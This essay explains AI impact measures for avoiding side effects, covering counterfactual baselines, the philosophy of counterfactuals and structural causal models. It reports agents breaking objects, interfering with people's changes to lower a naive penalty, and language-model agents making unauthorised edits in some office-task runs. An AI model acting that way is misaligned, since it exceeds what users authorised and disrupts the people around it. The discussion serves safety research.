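# Counterfactual baselines and the independence of variables in AI impact measures

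## What an impact measure is and why it needs a counterfactual

An impact measure quantifies how much an AI agent changes the world. Designers usually subtract it from the agent's reward as a penalty, so that the agent prefers the less disruptive of two ways to do a job. The penalty is meant to reduce side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not require and its designers did not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed avoiding side effects among five practical research problems, and several concrete measures followed. All of them compare the actual world with some other state or course of events, and much of the difficulty is in choosing what to compare it with.

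*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples that a good measure has to tell apart. In the first, an agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and it will break a vase if it takes the shortest path. In the second, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs. Both agents will by default do something irreversible, but only the first can avoid it and still complete its task, by taking a slightly longer path around the vase. A ban on all irreversible changes would protect the vase but also rule out the omelette. Having no rule would allow the omelette but also let the first agent break the vase.

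### Why designers do not simply list the forbidden changes

A designer who knows about the vase can subtract reward for breaking it. But Amodei and colleagues argue that there may be many kinds of "vase", such as an electrical socket the agent could short out or walls it could damage, and that it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such disruption. A reward function that mentions only one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that maximises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the explicit listing of safety constraints as labour-intensive and brittle.

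*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains the asymmetry by splitting the reward into two parts. The task part covers what the agent is for, which designers anticipate fairly well because they built the agent to do it. The environment part covers how the agent should behave whatever its task, so it has to deal with everything else that could happen.

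Recent work on language-model agents suggests how much labour a list takes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of 2,211 runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on a linked internal ticket when asked only to reply to a customer. The rate was 12.8% among runs that met the user's goal, but much of that comes from deliberately ambiguous requests, where any change before a clarifying question counts as a violation and there is no goal for the agent to miss. Among runs that met the goal on the 156 unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%. Scoring the runs required an explicit list for each task of which object the agent may edit, which fields it may change and whether it may notify anyone. Such lists are manageable for three software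 tools with a fixed menu of operations, but it is hard to see how anyone would write one for a physical setting such as a kitchen.

The alternative is to penalize change in general. Amodei and colleagues give two reasons this might work. Side effects are similar across tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so one penalty might work for many tasks. People have also already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disruption is more likely to make things worse than better. Neither reason implies that change is bad in itself, and there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Lindner and colleagues accordingly describe a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation of the environment part of the reward.

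### The decision process

Most of this literature works within reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns to act so as to collect reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes in detail. At each discrete time step t, the agent observes the state sₜ of its environment and chooses an action aₜ. It then receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. The transition function p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each next state.

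"Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future, so once the state and action are known, earlier history doesn't improve the prediction. This is convenient for impact measures, because the present state and the transition function are enough to predict what would happen if the agent stopped acting now.

An agent normally cares about later rewards as well as the next one. The return at step t is the sum

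Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal. An agent that arrives in 15 steps earns 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps earns about 0.84. The discount thus creates a mild preference for speed, which is enough to send an agent through a vase.

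A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The state value V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy. When no policy is named, V and Q here mean the values under the best policy, so V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over the actions available in s.

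Impact measures usually also need a no-op, an action that does nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. The general definition of a decision process does not guarantee that such an action exists. For example, in the small grid environments of Leike and colleagues, the agent can only move left, right, up or down.

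One of those environments illustrates a side effect in these terms. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal cell. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 at every step. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it back. The designers scored the agent with a second function that it never observed, which subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a continuous wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. The box's position is part of the state, but the agent's reward does not depend on it. Krakovna and colleagues found that a learning agent without an impact penalty takes the shortest path and leaves the box in the corner.

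### The penalised reward and its three parts

The general remedy is to replace the agent's reward at each step with

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here sₜ₊₁ is the state that the agent's action led to, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state that the measure compares it with. The deviation measure d turns their difference into a number, and the scale β, which some researchers write as λ, sets how much that number counts against the task reward. Lindner and colleagues find that this form covers most proposals, so designing an impact measure means choosing a baseline, a deviation measure and a scale.

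The scale β determines whether the agent treats the vase and the omelette differently, as some illustrative arithmetic shows. With Murphy's figures unchanged, suppose the path through the vase takes 15 steps and the path around it takes 17, so the detour lowers the return by about 0.017. If a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1, penalized once at the eighth step, the detour is better for any β above roughly 0.02. Suppose an omelette also brings a reward of 1 after 15 steps, with one egg broken at the eighth, again a deviation of 1. Cooking is then still worthwhile as long as β is below about 0.93. Between those limits, the agent spares the vase and makes the omelette.

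This comfortable range depends on the deviation measure. If d counts broken objects and the recipe calls for three eggs, the upper limit falls to about 0.31. An omelette of sixty eggs for the same reward leaves no workable β at all. (With some baselines the agent would also pay for the vase again at every later step, which changes the figures but not the dependence.)

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept whichever scored best on the hidden function that represents the designers' true preferences. This is a fair way to compare penalties at their best, but it does not help a designer set β in practice, because outside a test environment nobody has the hidden function written down.

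Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that any action displaces an enormous number of atoms, so the deviation measure is useful only if it picks out the differences that people care about. The measure also depends on how the designer describes the state. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which the designer may describe as a constant feature of a room or as a constantly changing one.

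The baseline is the other term in the comparison, and it does not have to be a good state of affairs. A world in which the agent did nothing may well be worse than the one in which it acted. The formula requires only that distance from the baseline tracks what the agent brought about. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that work on side effects uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, whereas other research uses a similar idea, the result of no action or no optimisation, as a value against which to judge performance.

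### Why the baseline is a counterfactual

The simplest penalty compares the present state with the agent's starting state. Amodei and colleagues call this approach very naive. Suppose an office robot starts work at nine, and by one o'clock rain has come in through an open window and someone has eaten a sandwich from the fridge. Both changes increase the penalty, although the robot caused neither.

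A penalty that the robot cannot affect does not distort its choices, because it is the same for every action. But the robot can lower this penalty by shutting the window or hiding the sandwich, since either act makes the present state more like the state at nine o'clock. An agent with this penalty therefore has a reason to resist change from any source, including the weather and people's ordinary activities. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference.

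The remedy is to compare the present with what would have happened otherwise. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future under a passive policy, in which the robot stands still. If the office robot had stood still all morning, the rain would still have come in and the sandwich would still be gone, so those changes don't count against it. But a vase that the robot knocked over would still be upright, so the robot is penalized for it. The baseline is now a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something, here the robot's conduct, had been different.

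The starting state works as a baseline when the agent is the only source of change, because the world would have stayed in that state if the agent had done nothing. The two baselines then coincide, as they do in the environment with the box. Experiments in such environments cannot show whether a penalty separates the agent's effects from changes with other causes.

Nobody observes the counterfactual state, because a robot that crossed the room did not also stand still. Naiff and Goel therefore list a prediction model among the things an agent needs to judge its own impact, along with a default world and a measure of impact. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of their small environments to obtain the results of the no-op, and left doing without one to future work. In a deterministic world with a perfect simulator, the designer can find out exactly what would have happened by running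 the simulator.

Chance complicates the counterfactual. A transition function gives only the probability that a gust of wind follows when the robot stands still. It doesn't determine whether this morning's gust would have come if the robot had stood still. Murphy notes a standard way to rewrite the function so that the next state is a fixed function of the present state, the action and a random noise term, which makes the decision process a structural equation model of the kind used in research on causality. A designer can then keep the noise from that morning and change only the action. Whether that gives the right counterfactual depends on what makes counterfactual statements true. Philosophers have answered in terms of the possible worlds most similar to ours, and causality researchers in terms of changes to one equation in a model.

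The comparison also assumes that one can replace "the robot cleaned" with "the robot stood still" and change nothing else about the morning except what follows from the replacement. But a robot that stands still all morning has usually broken down or lost power, and the people in the office may respond by calling a technician or doing the cleaning themselves. Holding their behaviour fixed when calculating the penalty means using a morning that might never have occurred, while letting it change means that the difference between the two mornings includes what they did as well as what the robot did.

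## Counterfactuals as truths about the closest possible worlds

"If the office robot had stood still, the vase would be intact" is a counterfactual. The most influential account of what makes such sentences true comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). Lewis's book *Counterfactuals* opens with "If kangaroos had not tails, they would topple over", which Arregui (2025), in a work also titled *Counterfactuals*, presents as a prototypical counterfactual. On Lewis's reading, it means roughly that kangaroos topple over in the situations where they have no tails but that are otherwise as much like ours as possible.

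A possible world is a complete way things could be, and one world is closer to ours than another if it resembles ours more. Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) notes that most philosophers use the framework without sharing that belief.

### The truth condition

Lewis's condition has two clauses. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if and only if

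- there is no possible world where A holds, or
- some world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not.

The first clause makes every counterfactual about an impossible supposition true by default, and the second covers all the ordinary cases. For example, the robot could stand still on a morning when the vase survives, or on one when a shelf collapses and breaks the vase anyway. The shelf did not collapse on the actual morning, and supposing that the robot stands still doesn't require it to. The morning when the vase survives is therefore closer to the actual one, so the sentence about the vase is true.

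In Stalnaker's simpler version, the counterfactual is true if C holds in the single A-world most similar to the actual one. The two versions usually agree, but Stalnaker's requires that there always be exactly one closest A-world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* tests this requirement with a 32-year-old who says "If I were older, I would be 35." Worlds where the speaker is 35 seem to tie with worlds where the speaker is some other age above 32. Lewis can then say that neither "I would be 35" nor "I would not be 35" is true, only that the speaker might be 35. Stalnaker has to make one of them true, but he replies that similarity is vague and that each sentence is true on some ways of making it precise.

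Lewis also argued that there may be no closest world. Suppose a one-inch line had been longer. For any world where it is longer, there is a closer one where it is longer by less. Stalnaker answered that in most contexts differences below some threshold, such as a millimetre, don't affect how close a world is.

The penalised reward in an impact measure fits Stalnaker's assumption of a single closest world, because it compares the actual state with one baseline state s′. If two outcomes of standing still are equally close, the designer needs a further rule to choose between them or average them.

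### Why adding to the supposition can reverse the verdict

Nelson Goodman noticed in 1947 that adding to the antecedent, or "if" clause, of a true counterfactual can make it false. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" may be true, while "If I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false. The closest worlds where I strike the match have oxygen, because the actual room does. The longer antecedent rules those worlds out, and the match doesn't light in the closest ones that remain, which are further away.

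The reversal is incompatible with a simpler theory, on which a counterfactual is true if C holds in every A-world within some fixed set. On that theory, if the match lights in every world of the set where I strike it, then it also lights in those where I strike it without oxygen. Lewis made the same point with a sequence that reverses repeatedly, which the main Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactuals reproduces. If I had shirked my duty, no harm would have followed. If you had shirked yours too, harm would have followed. If a third person had then done more than their duty, there would again have been no harm.

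The same can happen with a baseline. Perhaps the office floor would be dirty if the robot had stood still, but clean if the robot had stood still and the staff had noticed by ten o'clock. A designer who means the first supposition but writes the second gets a different baseline from the one intended.

Goodman raised a harder problem about the background facts. The match lights only if it is dry, so we seem to hold its dryness fixed when we imagine striking it. But suppose someone is making sure that no fire starts, and would strike the match only if it were wet. Then it seems false that the match would have lit if struck. To know whether we may hold the dryness fixed, we apparently must already know what would have been true if someone had struck the match, which is what we were trying to find out.

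On the closest-world account, the similarity ordering determines which facts stay fixed. The truth condition doesn't specify how to rank the worlds, and ordinary speakers rank them differently on different occasions. W. V. Quine gave the example of Caesar in command in Korea. Caesar would have used the atom bomb if we hold the weapons of the 1950s fixed, and catapults if we hold his own knowledge fixed. Quine doubted that there was a fact about which weapon Caesar would have used. Lewis concluded instead that the context, including the speaker's purposes, helps determine which similarities count.

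### The jumper and backtracking

An example from Frank Jackson (1977) shows how much depends on this. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, sets it at a tenth-floor window above a concrete pavement. Someone who is not suicidal can say "If I had jumped, I would have been killed," but can also say "If I had jumped, I would have done so only because someone had put a safety net in place." Each remark seems reasonable, but they can't both be true on one interpretation. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, discusses a similar rooftop dialogue and explains the difference by what each speaker holds fixed. In the first remark, the speaker holds fixed the absence of a net and traces the consequences of the jump. In the second, the speaker holds fixed their wish to live and works back to what must have led to the jump.

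Reasoning from a changed event to changed causes is called backtracking. Lewis regarded the non-backtracking reading as standard and held that we should use it when asking what causes what. On that reading, the past stays as it was until the supposed event, or just before it.

Backtracking would corrupt an impact measure by crediting the agent with effects it didn't have. Suppose the only thing likely to stop the robot is a power cut, which would also stop the freezer. A backtracking reasoner argues that if the robot had stood still, it would have been because of a power cut, and so the food would have thawed. The measure then counts the frozen food as a deviation that the robot caused. On the standard reading, the power is on until the robot stops and stays on afterwards, so the food is frozen whether or not the robot stops.

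### The problem of determinism

Keeping the past fixed is harder if the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that the state of the world at an early time and the laws together settle everything later. Dorr asks what would have happened if you had blinked once more than you did while reading a sentence. Under determinism, the actual distant past and the actual laws entail that you did not blink that extra time. If the distant past would have been the same and the laws would still have held, as it is natural to say, then you would have both blinked and not blinked that extra time.

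The same problem arises for a robot whose controller computed "move" from its program and sensor readings. The controller could have computed "stand still" instead only if something earlier had been different or a circuit had violated the laws of physics.

Dorr rejects the conclusion that counterfactuals are useless in a deterministic world, because we can easily make sensible counterfactual judgements about simple deterministic worlds of dominoes or billiard balls. Gallow keeps both the past and the laws fixed by denying that if two things would have been true, whatever follows from them together would also have been true. Most of the debate has been between Lewis, who allows a small breach of the laws, and philosophers such as Dorr, who allow a slightly different past.

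### Lewis's ranking and the Nixon objection

Lewis set out his answer in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). He ranked the considerations that make a world similar to ours, in the sense that matters for the standard reading:

1. Avoid large violations of the actual laws, of many kinds and in many places.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which the facts match ours perfectly.
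3. Avoid even small, localised violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to facts that match ours only approximately, however much we care about them.

Under determinism, the closest world where you blink therefore has exactly our history until shortly before the blink. Then a small miracle occurs, Lewis's term for a local exception to one of our laws. A few extra neurons fire, and everything afterwards follows the actual laws. The miracle breaks the third rule, but it allows a perfect match with all of our earlier history, and the second rule, which favors such a match, takes priority.

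The ranking looks odd, but it answers an objection from Kit Fine (1975), who gave this example: "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." The sentence seems true if the button worked. But a world where Nixon presses the button and a wire fails is much more like ours than a world in ruins is, so the sentence would be false if closeness meant overall resemblance. Jonathan Bennett observes in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* that banning miracles from the closest worlds would solve the problem. Lewis couldn't accept the ban, because without any miracle the past would have to differ.

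Lewis's ranking gives the right verdict without it. The world with the failed wire needs a second small miracle, and it still doesn't match ours perfectly, since Nixon remembers pressing the button. The extra miracle achieves only an approximate match, which counts for little or nothing. A perfect match would require erasing the memory and every other trace, which would take a large and varied miracle. So the world with the holocaust is closer. The reply works, but the ranking no longer reflects the everyday notion of similarity. Lewis chose its weights to yield the counterfactuals that people accept.

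### Elga's egg

Lewis wanted the ranking to explain why the future depends on the present while the past does not, without building a direction of time into the theory. His explanation was that an event usually leaves many traces, so a small miracle should be enough to prevent it, but it should take a very large one to prevent it and still have the later world match the actual one.

Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that this is false in many ordinary cases. Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it is cooked. In reverse, the egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and the air converge to throw it up into its shell, which seals around it. This requires precise coordination among a huge number of molecules, so a very small disturbance would prevent it.

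Elga therefore takes the actual state of the world at 8:05, shifts a few molecules in the pan, and runs the laws backwards from there. The coordinated waves never form, so going back in time, the egg sits in the pan, cools and eventually rots. Forwards in time, rotten slime in a pan gradually turns into what looks like a freshly fried egg. Gretta never cracked an egg, and her memory of doing so is false. This history is extremely improbable, but it contains only one small miracle and matches ours perfectly from 8:05 onwards. Lewis's ranking therefore gives no reason to think that the ordinary world, where Gretta leaves the egg uncracked and the pan stays empty, is closer.

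Elga includes shattering glass among the processes with this sensitivity, so the objection applies to the vase. If the closest world where the robot misses the vase were the kind Elga describes, the shards would be on the floor anyway, and a penalty that used that world as its baseline would register no impact.

Several rival theories draw on statistical mechanics instead. David Albert and Barry Loewer hold fixed the present large-scale state of the world and, roughly, the large-scale state of the early universe. Dorr points out the odd result that, if Atlantis existed but left no large-scale traces, then on their view it is probably true that Atlantis would never have existed if I had raised my arm. He prefers to hold approximate history fixed up to a time set by context, and sees no deep reason to avoid building the direction of time into the theory. Lewis avoided this to leave room for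 backward causation. Designers of impact measures don't have that concern, and their transition function already runs from earlier states to later ones. They can stipulate the asymmetry even though Elga's objection defeats Lewis's explanation of it.

### Keeping the laws and changing the past

Lewis considered letting the past differ slightly instead of breaking a law, but he doubted that the differences could stay small, because small differences tend to grow. Dorr replies that our best deterministic theories are continuous, so if the past is finite, an initial state close enough to the actual one produces a history as close to ours as we like, for as long as we like. This growth is then useful, because invisible differences can become a different pattern of firing neurons within seconds. Similarly, Dorr expects that for each number on a roulette wheel, some lawful history stays very close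 to ours until the wheel spins and then has the ball land on that number. This relies partly on a conjecture from statistical mechanics that he doesn't expect anyone to prove soon, though he argues that the field's success supports it.

His positive case uses the example of Frank, who has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true. In a public debate, Frank's opponent Nancy argues that the law has exceptions. If the past would have been exactly the same whatever happened at the debate, then any change to the debate would have required a breach of the law. So if someone had put a drink of water in front of Frank, he would have spent his working life defending a falsehood, which is absurd. Frank would also have no need to regret any foolish act, since he could reflect that acting otherwise would have made his life's work false.

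A defender of the fixed past needs an equally absurd example on the other side. Dorr tries to construct one with Lavinia, who has devoted her career to defending the claim that the early universe and the laws together rule out a glass of water on her lectern. If someone had put a glass there, she would have devoted her career to a mistake. That hardly seems strange, given what she chose to defend. Laws can be simple enough for someone to believe and defend, but a description of the early universe precise enough to settle where the glasses are is far too complex for anyone to grasp. This difference gives Dorr an advantage, though he presents his argument as a comparison of drawbacks, not a refutation.

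One objection is that if the past would have been different had you blinked, your blinking seems to affect the past. Dorr answers that Lewis's view also needs the past to depend on the act to some extent, because his miracle comes slightly before the act. A view without any such dependence would imply that if I had started driving at noon, I would have been in my kitchen until noon and then teleported to the car.

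A comet strike is a harder case. Suppose everyone in line for the presidency was in Washington yesterday. It seems that if a big comet had hit the city then, the country would have had no president. But under the laws of nature, a comet could have hit the city only if it had been moving differently for weeks, and astronomers would then have raised the alarm. Dorr allows that the judgement about the president may be mistaken. He also suggests holding events on Earth fixed, so that lawful but very unlikely coincidences keep the astronomers from seeing the comet, but those coincidences seem about as strange as a small miracle.

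Gallow shows that both positions cause a problem for causal decision theory, according to which you should choose the act that would bring about the best expected outcome. In one example, you are certain that there are no miracles. Bet a pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet b pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. You should obviously take a. But on Lewis's view, if you take a, then taking b would have involved a miracle and paid $11. If you take b, then taking a would have involved a miracle and paid nothing. So b looks better whichever you take. A parallel bet on the initial state of the universe raises the same problem for Dorr's view. He doubts that judgements about such far-fetched choices are reliable.

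### What would have happened if the robot had done nothing

Suppose the robot knocks over the vase at ten o'clock. On Lewis's account, the closest world where it does nothing matches ours until just before ten, when a small miracle flips a bit in the controller. On Dorr's account, the laws hold, and an undetectable difference in the past grows until it flips the same bit. In both worlds, the office looks as it does in ours until the bit flips, and the vase survives. The dispute over determinism therefore rarely changes an impact measure's baseline.

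In other cases, the time at which the two histories diverge changes the baseline more. If the robot is carrying a tray at walking pace, a later divergence means it has to stop more abruptly, and it may drop the tray. To get a baseline in which the robot first puts the tray down, a designer has to let the histories diverge several seconds earlier, but Lewis's second rule favours the latest divergence that a small miracle can achieve.

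Lewis's ranking seems to give an unwelcome answer when the robot has to do nothing all morning. Suppose the staff ask it for help every half hour, and its program would normally respond. A working robot would need a small miracle each time to ignore every request. A single miracle at nine o'clock could instead disable its controller until noon. Both histories match ours perfectly until nine, so the one with fewer miracles, in which the robot is broken, is closer. A technician's visit then becomes part of what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

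The designer can rule this out by supposing that the robot is working and stands still, much as the first speaker at the window supposes that there is no net. Lewis let context settle such matters in conversation, where listeners can usually tell what the speaker means. A program that calculates a penalty has no such context, so the designer has to state whether the robot is working and what the staff believe about it.

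## Counterfactuals as interventions in a causal model

A structural causal model records such stipulations by listing the variables that matter, such as the robot's path and the state of the vase, and giving an equation for how each depends on the others. To work out what would have happened if the robot had taken another path, we replace the equation for the path and solve the rest again. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed this account of counterfactuals. According to *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024), it is now perhaps the most common way to represent causality in computer science and the social sciences.

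### Variables, equations and the do-operator

Halpern (2018), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, illustrates the definition with a forest fire. The variable L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and FF is 1 if there is a fire. These variables are endogenous, meaning that each has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. An exogenous variable, whose value is set outside the model, represents the factors that determine whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist acts. If either source is enough to start a fire, the equation for the fire is FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD).

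The equations have a direction. FF depends on L, but FF does not appear in the equation for L, so changing the fire does not affect the lightning. A model is recursive if we can order its variables so that none depends on a later one. Once the exogenous variables have their values, a recursive model has exactly one solution, which we find by working through the variables in that order.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and keeps all the other equations. Whether real mechanisms can change one at a time like this is a separate question, and the assumption that they can is called modularity. Suppose lightning strikes and the arsonist also drops a match. After do(L = 0), which removes the lightning, there is still a fire if one source is enough, but not if both are needed.

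*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) notes that an intervention in a recursive model affects only variables downstream of the one it sets. In the earlier example, a power cut is the only thing likely to stop the robot. Setting the robot to stand still discards the equation that connects it to the power supply, so the power stays on and the food in the freezer stays frozen. The direction of the equations thus rules out backtracking, which Lewis needed a ranking of worlds to exclude.

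The modeller decides which variables are exogenous. In Halpern and Piermont's example, interest rates are endogenous in a model for the Federal Reserve, which sets them, but exogenous in a model for a company deciding whether to borrow. Their definition allows interventions only on endogenous variables, so a model for an impact measure must treat the robot's action as endogenous.

### The tremor and the vase

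Suppose a vase stands beside the short path through an office. A tremor shakes the building with probability 0.1 on any morning and always breaks the vase. The vase is fragile with probability 0.5, and if it is fragile, the robot also breaks it by taking the short path. The robot takes that path with probability 0.8 if there is a tremor and 0.4 if there is not, perhaps because the shaking makes it hurry back to its charger. The equation for the vase is

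B = 1 if T = 1, or if R = 1 and F = 1; otherwise B = 0

where T stands for a tremor, R for the short path, F for a fragile vase and B for a broken one. T and F are background factors. The robot's path needs a third background factor N, a random number between 0 and 1. R is 1 if N is below 0.8 on a morning with a tremor, or below 0.4 on a morning without one. This gives four kinds of morning:

| Tremor | Short path | Probability | Probability of this and a broken vase |
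|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Yes | No | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| No | Yes | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| No | No | 0.54 | 0 |

One morning the robot takes the short path and the vase breaks. How likely is it that the vase would have broken if the robot had stayed away?

We might look at the mornings when the robot stays away. These have a total probability of 0.56, and the probability that the robot stays away and the vase breaks is 0.02, so the answer would be 0.02/0.56, or about 0.036. This is ordinary conditioning, P(B = 1 | R = 0).

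Alternatively, we could compute the result of do(R = 0). The robot's path no longer depends on the tremor, and the tremor keeps its original probability. The vase then breaks with probability 0.10.

Neither calculation uses what happened on the morning in question. Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals does, in three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background factors from the observations. The robot took the short path and the vase broke, which has a probability of 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. There is a tremor in 0.08 of that, so the probability of a tremor rises to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31.
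2. Action: replace the equation for R with R = 0 and leave the equation for B alone.
3. Prediction: solve the altered model with the updated probabilities. With R = 0, the vase breaks only if T = 1, so it breaks with probability 0.31.

*A Semantics for Counterfactuals in Quantum Causal Models* (2023) describes these steps as explaining the past, changing history as little as possible to fit the supposition, and predicting what follows. The observations also raise the probability that the vase was fragile to about 0.85, but this makes no difference once the robot is removed.

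The three answers differ because they use different evidence about the tremor. With the robot away, only a tremor can break the vase, so each answer is the probability of a tremor. When the robot itself chooses to stay away, its choice is evidence against a tremor and lowers the probability from 0.10 to 0.036. When we set the path by intervention, we learn nothing about the tremor, so the probability stays at 0.10. On the actual morning, the robot's choice of the short path raises the probability to 0.18, and the broken vase raises it to 0.31.

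*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) treats the simpler calculations as special cases of the procedure. The procedure reduces to conditioning without the action step, and it gives the effect of an intervention without the abduction step.

An impact measure can give a misleading penalty if it uses the wrong choice among conditioning, intervention and counterfactual. If a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1, the expected penalty is 1 minus the probability that the vase would have been broken anyway. This is 0.96 with conditioning, 0.90 with the intervention and 0.69 with the counterfactual. For a robot that has taken the short path and left a broken vase, the two higher figures include a penalty for damage that a tremor would have caused. If the building has a seismograph, the designer can add its reading to the observations, and the expected penalty is then 1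 if there was no tremor and 0 if there was one.

The same distinction matters for current systems that generate video of what a car's camera would see. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) defines the target as the result of a different driving action in the same realised world, where the other road users move as they did. A model that receives only the earlier footage and the new action predicts something else, because it has no access to what happened next. If a pedestrian stepped into the road in the recording, the pedestrian in the generated video may stay on the pavement. The remedy is again abduction, which here means inferring the state of the world from the rest of the recording before changing the action.

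### Models that agree on every intervention

The three steps require more knowledge than an intervention does. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that two models can have the same graph and give the same results for every intervention but give different results for counterfactuals.

Suppose a vase falls on half of all mornings, whether or not the robot passes. In one model, a strong wind blows on half the mornings and knocks the vase over whatever the robot does. In another, the table leans left or right with equal probability. If it leans left, the vase falls only if the robot brushes past. If it leans right, the vase falls unless the robot brushes past and steadies it. In both models, the vase falls with probability 0.5 whether we send the robot past it or keep the robot away. But if the robot passed and the vase fell, the wind model implies that the vase would have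 fallen without the robot, while the table model implies that it would have survived.

We can't tell these models apart by running more trials with the robot's path, although we might by looking at the table. A transition function has the same limitation. Rewriting it with a noise term, as Murphy describes, turns it into a structural model, but there can be several ways to do this, and they can imply different baselines for the same morning.

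### What Galles and Pearl claimed

Lewis evaluates the counterfactual by finding the closest world where the robot stays away, while Pearl changes an equation in the causal model. Galles and Pearl concluded in 1998 that, for recursive models, the causal framework places no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those of Lewis's framework. Halpern observes that other researchers seem to have accepted this, but he finds the claim unclear and the argument for it flawed.

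Recursive models add a restriction to Lewis's account, called reversibility, which Galles and Pearl identified. Suppose there is no party tonight. If there were a party and Ann came, Ben would come, and if there were a party and Ben came, Ann would come. But if there were a party, neither would come. Reversibility rules out this combination, but Lewis's account allows it. The closest world with a party can be one where both stay home, while the closest world with a party that at least one of them attends is one where both come. Halpern gives a structure of this form with three unnamed variables.

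No recursive causal model fits this description. One of the two has to be earlier in the order of variables. If Ann is earlier, whether she comes to a party does not depend on Ben. Since she would come if Ben were there, she would come anyway, which contradicts the claim that neither would come. The same argument applies if Ben is earlier.

Pearl told Halpern in 2010 that he had meant the word "recursive" to restrict the closest-world structures as well. Nobody had defined the term for these structures, so Halpern did. A closest-world structure is recursive if its variables can be ordered so that, in the closest worlds, setting a later variable never changes an earlier one. Halpern also requires a single closest world for each setting, as Stalnaker did, and a world for every combination of values.

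Halpern proves that the accounts match under that restriction. For every recursive causal model, there is a recursive closest-world structure in which the same sentences are true, and the reverse also holds. To build the structure from the model, he treats each assignment of values to the variables as a world. The closest world where X = x is the solution of the equations after do(X = x), with the background factors unchanged. For example, suppose the match was lit and lightning struck. If the fire needed both, the closest world where the match is not lit has lightning but no fire. If either was enough, that world still has a fire.

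Recursive causal models are therefore a special case of Lewis's framework, though they do not rely on his particular ranking of worlds. The equations determine which world counts as closest, so the designer has to find the right equations instead of judging how similar worlds are. This is usually easier when designing an office robot, but it assumes the causal knowledge that Lewis hoped to explain.

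### Where the match breaks down

The match fails for some models with feedback. Halpern describes three variables arranged in a circle. Each is 1 exactly when the one before it is 1 and the one after it is 0. The equations have a unique solution under every intervention, but they give these results:

- Setting X₁ to 1 makes X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 0.
- Setting X₂ to 1 makes X₃ = 1 and X₁ = 0.
- Setting X₃ to 1 makes X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0.

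No ordering of worlds by closeness can produce all of these results. Consider a closest world where at least one of the variables is 1. If X₁ is 1 there, it is also a closest world where X₁ is 1, so by the first result X₂ is 1 and X₃ is 0. It is then also a closest world where X₂ is 1, so by the second result X₃ is 1, which is a contradiction. Starting with X₂ or X₃ leads to the same contradiction.

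This argument begins by supposing that X₁ or X₂ or X₃ is 1. Galles and Pearl had set aside an axiom about antecedents containing "or" because their language had no such antecedents. Halpern shows that this was a mistake, since a proof can use sentences containing "or" to reach a conclusion that doesn't contain it.

The failure probably matters little in practice. Halpern knows of no interesting real situation that requires a model with feedback and unique solutions, and he doubts that such models represent causation well. Some equations in physics, such as those relating pressure and volume, are circular, but adding time to the model may remove the circularity. The decision processes used in work on impact measures already include time. Each state depends only on earlier states, actions and noise, so the model is recursive and Halpern's positive result applies.

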